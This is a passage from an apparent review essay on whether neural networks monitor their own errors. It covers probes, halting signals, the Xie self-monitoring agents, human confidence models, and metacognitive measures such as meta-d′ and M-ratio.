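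A probe, a small readout trained on a network's internal states, can find information that the final answer lacks. Iuzzolino and colleagues trained a second network that recognised unfamiliar images better from the first network's changing output than from its final output. However, only the researchers saw the second network's results, and the first network ran as before. Goetschalckx and colleagues' reaction-time measure is also of this kind. In the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that improved a language model's decisions about when to use tools. They note that this relied on outside intervention, not on the model's own judgment.

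That objection depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. *SCI* (Meesala, 2025) adds a controller to a classifier whose answers vary slightly between runs because random parts of it are switched off. The controller uses an entropy-based confidence score to decide whether to run the classifier again, stop or abstain. It used up to three or four times as many runs on misclassified inputs as on correct ones for handwritten digits and machine bearings, and 1.4 times as many for heart recordings. Only the controller uses the signal, so the system uses its own signal only if the controller counts as part of it. The signal's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.63 on digits, 0.70 on heart recordings and 0.86 on bearings. Those figures alone cannot show that the signal adds information beyond the final confidence. Testing that would require comparing answers with equal final confidence.

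The Tiny Recursive Model is trained to output a halting signal, which may well add information about errors because its training labels record whether the answer is right. The signal ended the run in Dillon's tests but not in Jolicoeur-Martineau's, so whether the model uses it depends on how the model is run. A gate trained with Adaptive Computation Time always affects when the model stops, but it may reflect only that more computation would not help.

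Feedback counts as self-monitoring only if the returning signal carries information about likely errors and that information changes later iterations. Feedback alone is not enough, because every looped network feeds its state back into the next iteration. A rule that stops when the state settles is a simple case of a system acting on its own trajectory, but it fails at false fixed points, where the state settles on a wrong answer. A fuller case would be a network that detects disagreement between its successive answers and then processes the input differently.

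### A thermostat also stops itself

A thermostat switches the heating off when the temperature reaches a setting, but people don't credit it with self-knowledge. On a deflationary view, a stopping rule does the same thing with a different number, and calling it "self-monitoring" adds nothing to the description.

The view is persuasive for exit confidence, which is a property of the answer. Exit confidence measures how strongly the features of the image support "horse" over "dog". The view is also plausible for some trained halting outputs. A network that stops when a Sudoku grid has no conflicts may only be checking the grid, as a separate program could.

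A network that runs longer on difficult images may have learned a link between certain features and a longer run, without any estimate of its own error. A similar problem arose in research on animals. In early experiments, animals that could decline difficult trials did so in a pattern that suggested they knew when they were likely to fail. Computer simulations then reproduced the pattern with simple learning from rewards and avoidance of stimuli that had led to punishment.

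Some philosophers and psychologists use a stricter definition that requires a belief about one's own mind. They argue that if unconscious prediction were enough, keeping one's balance would also count as metacognition, which seems absurd. No network described so far would meet this definition.

On the functional view, whether a signal counts as self-monitoring depends on what it does. An ordinary thermostat doesn't monitor itself, because it tracks the temperature of the room and has no information about whether its own reading is correct. But if a thermostat had two sensors and took a third reading whenever they disagreed, it would have a very simple form of self-monitoring, because it would be responding to a sign that its own measurement was unreliable.

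Human confidence may also have a simple basis. *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence* describes an experiment in which people judged the orientation of an image and then rated their confidence. The paper models their decisions with a network whose activity settles into one of several stable patterns, each representing a choice. The dynamics of the decision itself reproduced the relationship between accuracy, response time and confidence for every participant, as well as the tendency to respond faster after a confident trial.

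Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, tested seven possible rules for how people compute confidence. They ran RTNet on the digit task and fitted each rule to the confidence ratings of the 60 participants. The best-fitting rule used the difference in accumulated evidence between the two leading answers, which is similar to the margin that some early exits use. Its average advantage on a standard measure of fit was 12 points over the next-best rule, 22 over entropy and 81 over the probability of the chosen answer. If people can compute confidence this simply, the simplicity of a network's signal is not a reason to deny that the network monitors itself.

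A good model of confidence ratings is not necessarily a model of self-monitoring. In Shekhar and colleagues' version of RTNet, the confidence rule is applied to the evidence after the decision, and three cut-offs convert that evidence into a rating from 1 to 4. The rating has no effect on the network, whereas people can use their confidence to decide whether to take another look or ask someone else.

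Later work with animals and young children supports the functional view, because it suggests that monitoring can guide behaviour without an explicit belief such as "I have forgotten". Activity in one part of the rat brain tracks how certain a choice is, independently of recent rewards. Children of 20 months ask for help when they cannot remember where a toy is, long before they can talk about what they know.

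The deflationary view therefore seems right about fixed thresholds, but the functional view is stronger when a signal identifies errors that confidence alone would not and changes what the system does next. Even such self-monitoring doesn't imply that the system has feelings or beliefs about itself.

### Monitors that a network ignores

Connecting a monitor to a network does not ensure that the network uses it. *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) tested this with small recurrent agents that had to find food and avoid predators in a simulated world. The agents had three self-monitoring modules. One produced measures of confidence and surprise, another predicted the agent's own internal state five steps ahead, and the third estimated how long an interval "felt" and used that estimate to adjust the weight given to future rewards.

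In the added-on version, the modules' outputs were extra inputs that the agent could learn to use or ignore. In the integrated version, the agent's decisions depended on them. Low confidence increased exploration during training, surprise caused fast and slow parts of the network to exchange information, and the predicted state went directly to the layer that chose actions.

The added-on modules were almost inert. In one run that Xie examined closely, confidence averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of only 0.002 over 10,000 steps. Xie also changed the modules' outputs artificially to see whether they mattered, and moving confidence by 0.5 left the agent's action probabilities almost unchanged. This directly tests the condition of use, and researchers could apply it to any signal that a network feeds back to itself.

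Xie then compared the versions in a harder world, where predators changed their behaviour, some food was poisonous and observations were noisy. The score is the amount of food eaten per death, averaged over 20 training runs of 50,000 steps:

| Version | Food per death |
|---|---|
| Added-on modules | 0.90 |
| Added-on modules, trained on random targets | 0.98 |
| No self-monitoring | 1.03 |
| Integrated modules | 1.08 |
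| No self-monitoring, larger network | 1.18 |

The integrated version scored 0.62 standard deviations higher than the added-on one, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.06). It scored only 0.15 standard deviations higher than the agent with no self-monitoring (*p* = 0.67). A larger network without any modules scored highest, but its lead over the integrated version was not significant either. Integration also doubled the number of inputs to the layer that chose actions, so extra capacity could explain some of the improvement.

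When Xie integrated one module output at a time, sending the predicted state to the action layer gave a score of 1.04, compared with 0.96 for confidence and 0.94 for surprise. Confidence may have had little effect because it had no training target of its own. The module's training loss was based on its predictions of the next internal state. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where to connect a monitor than about the value of a monitor that can predict errors.

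### Measuring monitoring apart from task skill

A network can get a high AUROC for recognising its errors merely because it is good at the task. When evidence is strong, most answers are right, and the few errors tend to occur close to the boundary between classes, where confidence is low. A more accurate network can therefore reach a higher AUROC even if it makes worse use of its evidence to recognise errors.

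Liu and colleagues describe measures from psychology that try to correct for this. They rest on signal detection theory, which treats each decision as a noisy measurement compared with a cut-off. Task sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the average measurements for two classes, in units of the noise. Metacognitive sensitivity, meta-*d*′, is the task sensitivity that would produce the observed link between confidence and correctness if confidence used all the evidence behind the decision. The two measures can be combined as a ratio or a difference:

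$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}, \qquad \text{M-diff} = \text{meta-}d' - d'$$

Here are two invented networks on a task with two equally common classes, assuming bell-shaped noise and no bias towards either class:

| Network | Accuracy (%) | *d*′ | AUROC if confidence used all the evidence | Measured AUROC | meta-*d*′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
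| B | 69 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Network A has the higher AUROC, so its confidence scores are better for catching errors. But those scores separate correct answers from errors less well than its evidence allows, while network B's scores make full use of its evidence. Network B therefore monitors itself more efficiently, as measured by M-ratio.

The M-ratio can also exceed 1, which means that confidence includes information beyond the evidence behind the decision. This could happen if a signal drew on earlier exits or on how long the network's state took to settle. If such a signal had an M-ratio above 1 while the final confidence had a ratio of 1 or less, that would be good evidence that the trajectory adds information.

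These measures depend on assumptions about the noise, and they suit tasks with a few fixed answers better than open-ended writing. Their results can also change with how researchers obtain the confidence scores. Newer measures based on information theory estimate how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and they require fewer assumptions.

In the language models that Liu and colleagues surveyed, metacognitive sensitivity and efficiency were generally weak to moderate. Long written reasoning sometimes made models better at a task but worse at judging their own answers, so researchers need to measure the two separately. The survey also found that models often contained information about likely failure but did not act on it. An M-ratio cannot detect this problem because it measures only how informative a model's confidence is.
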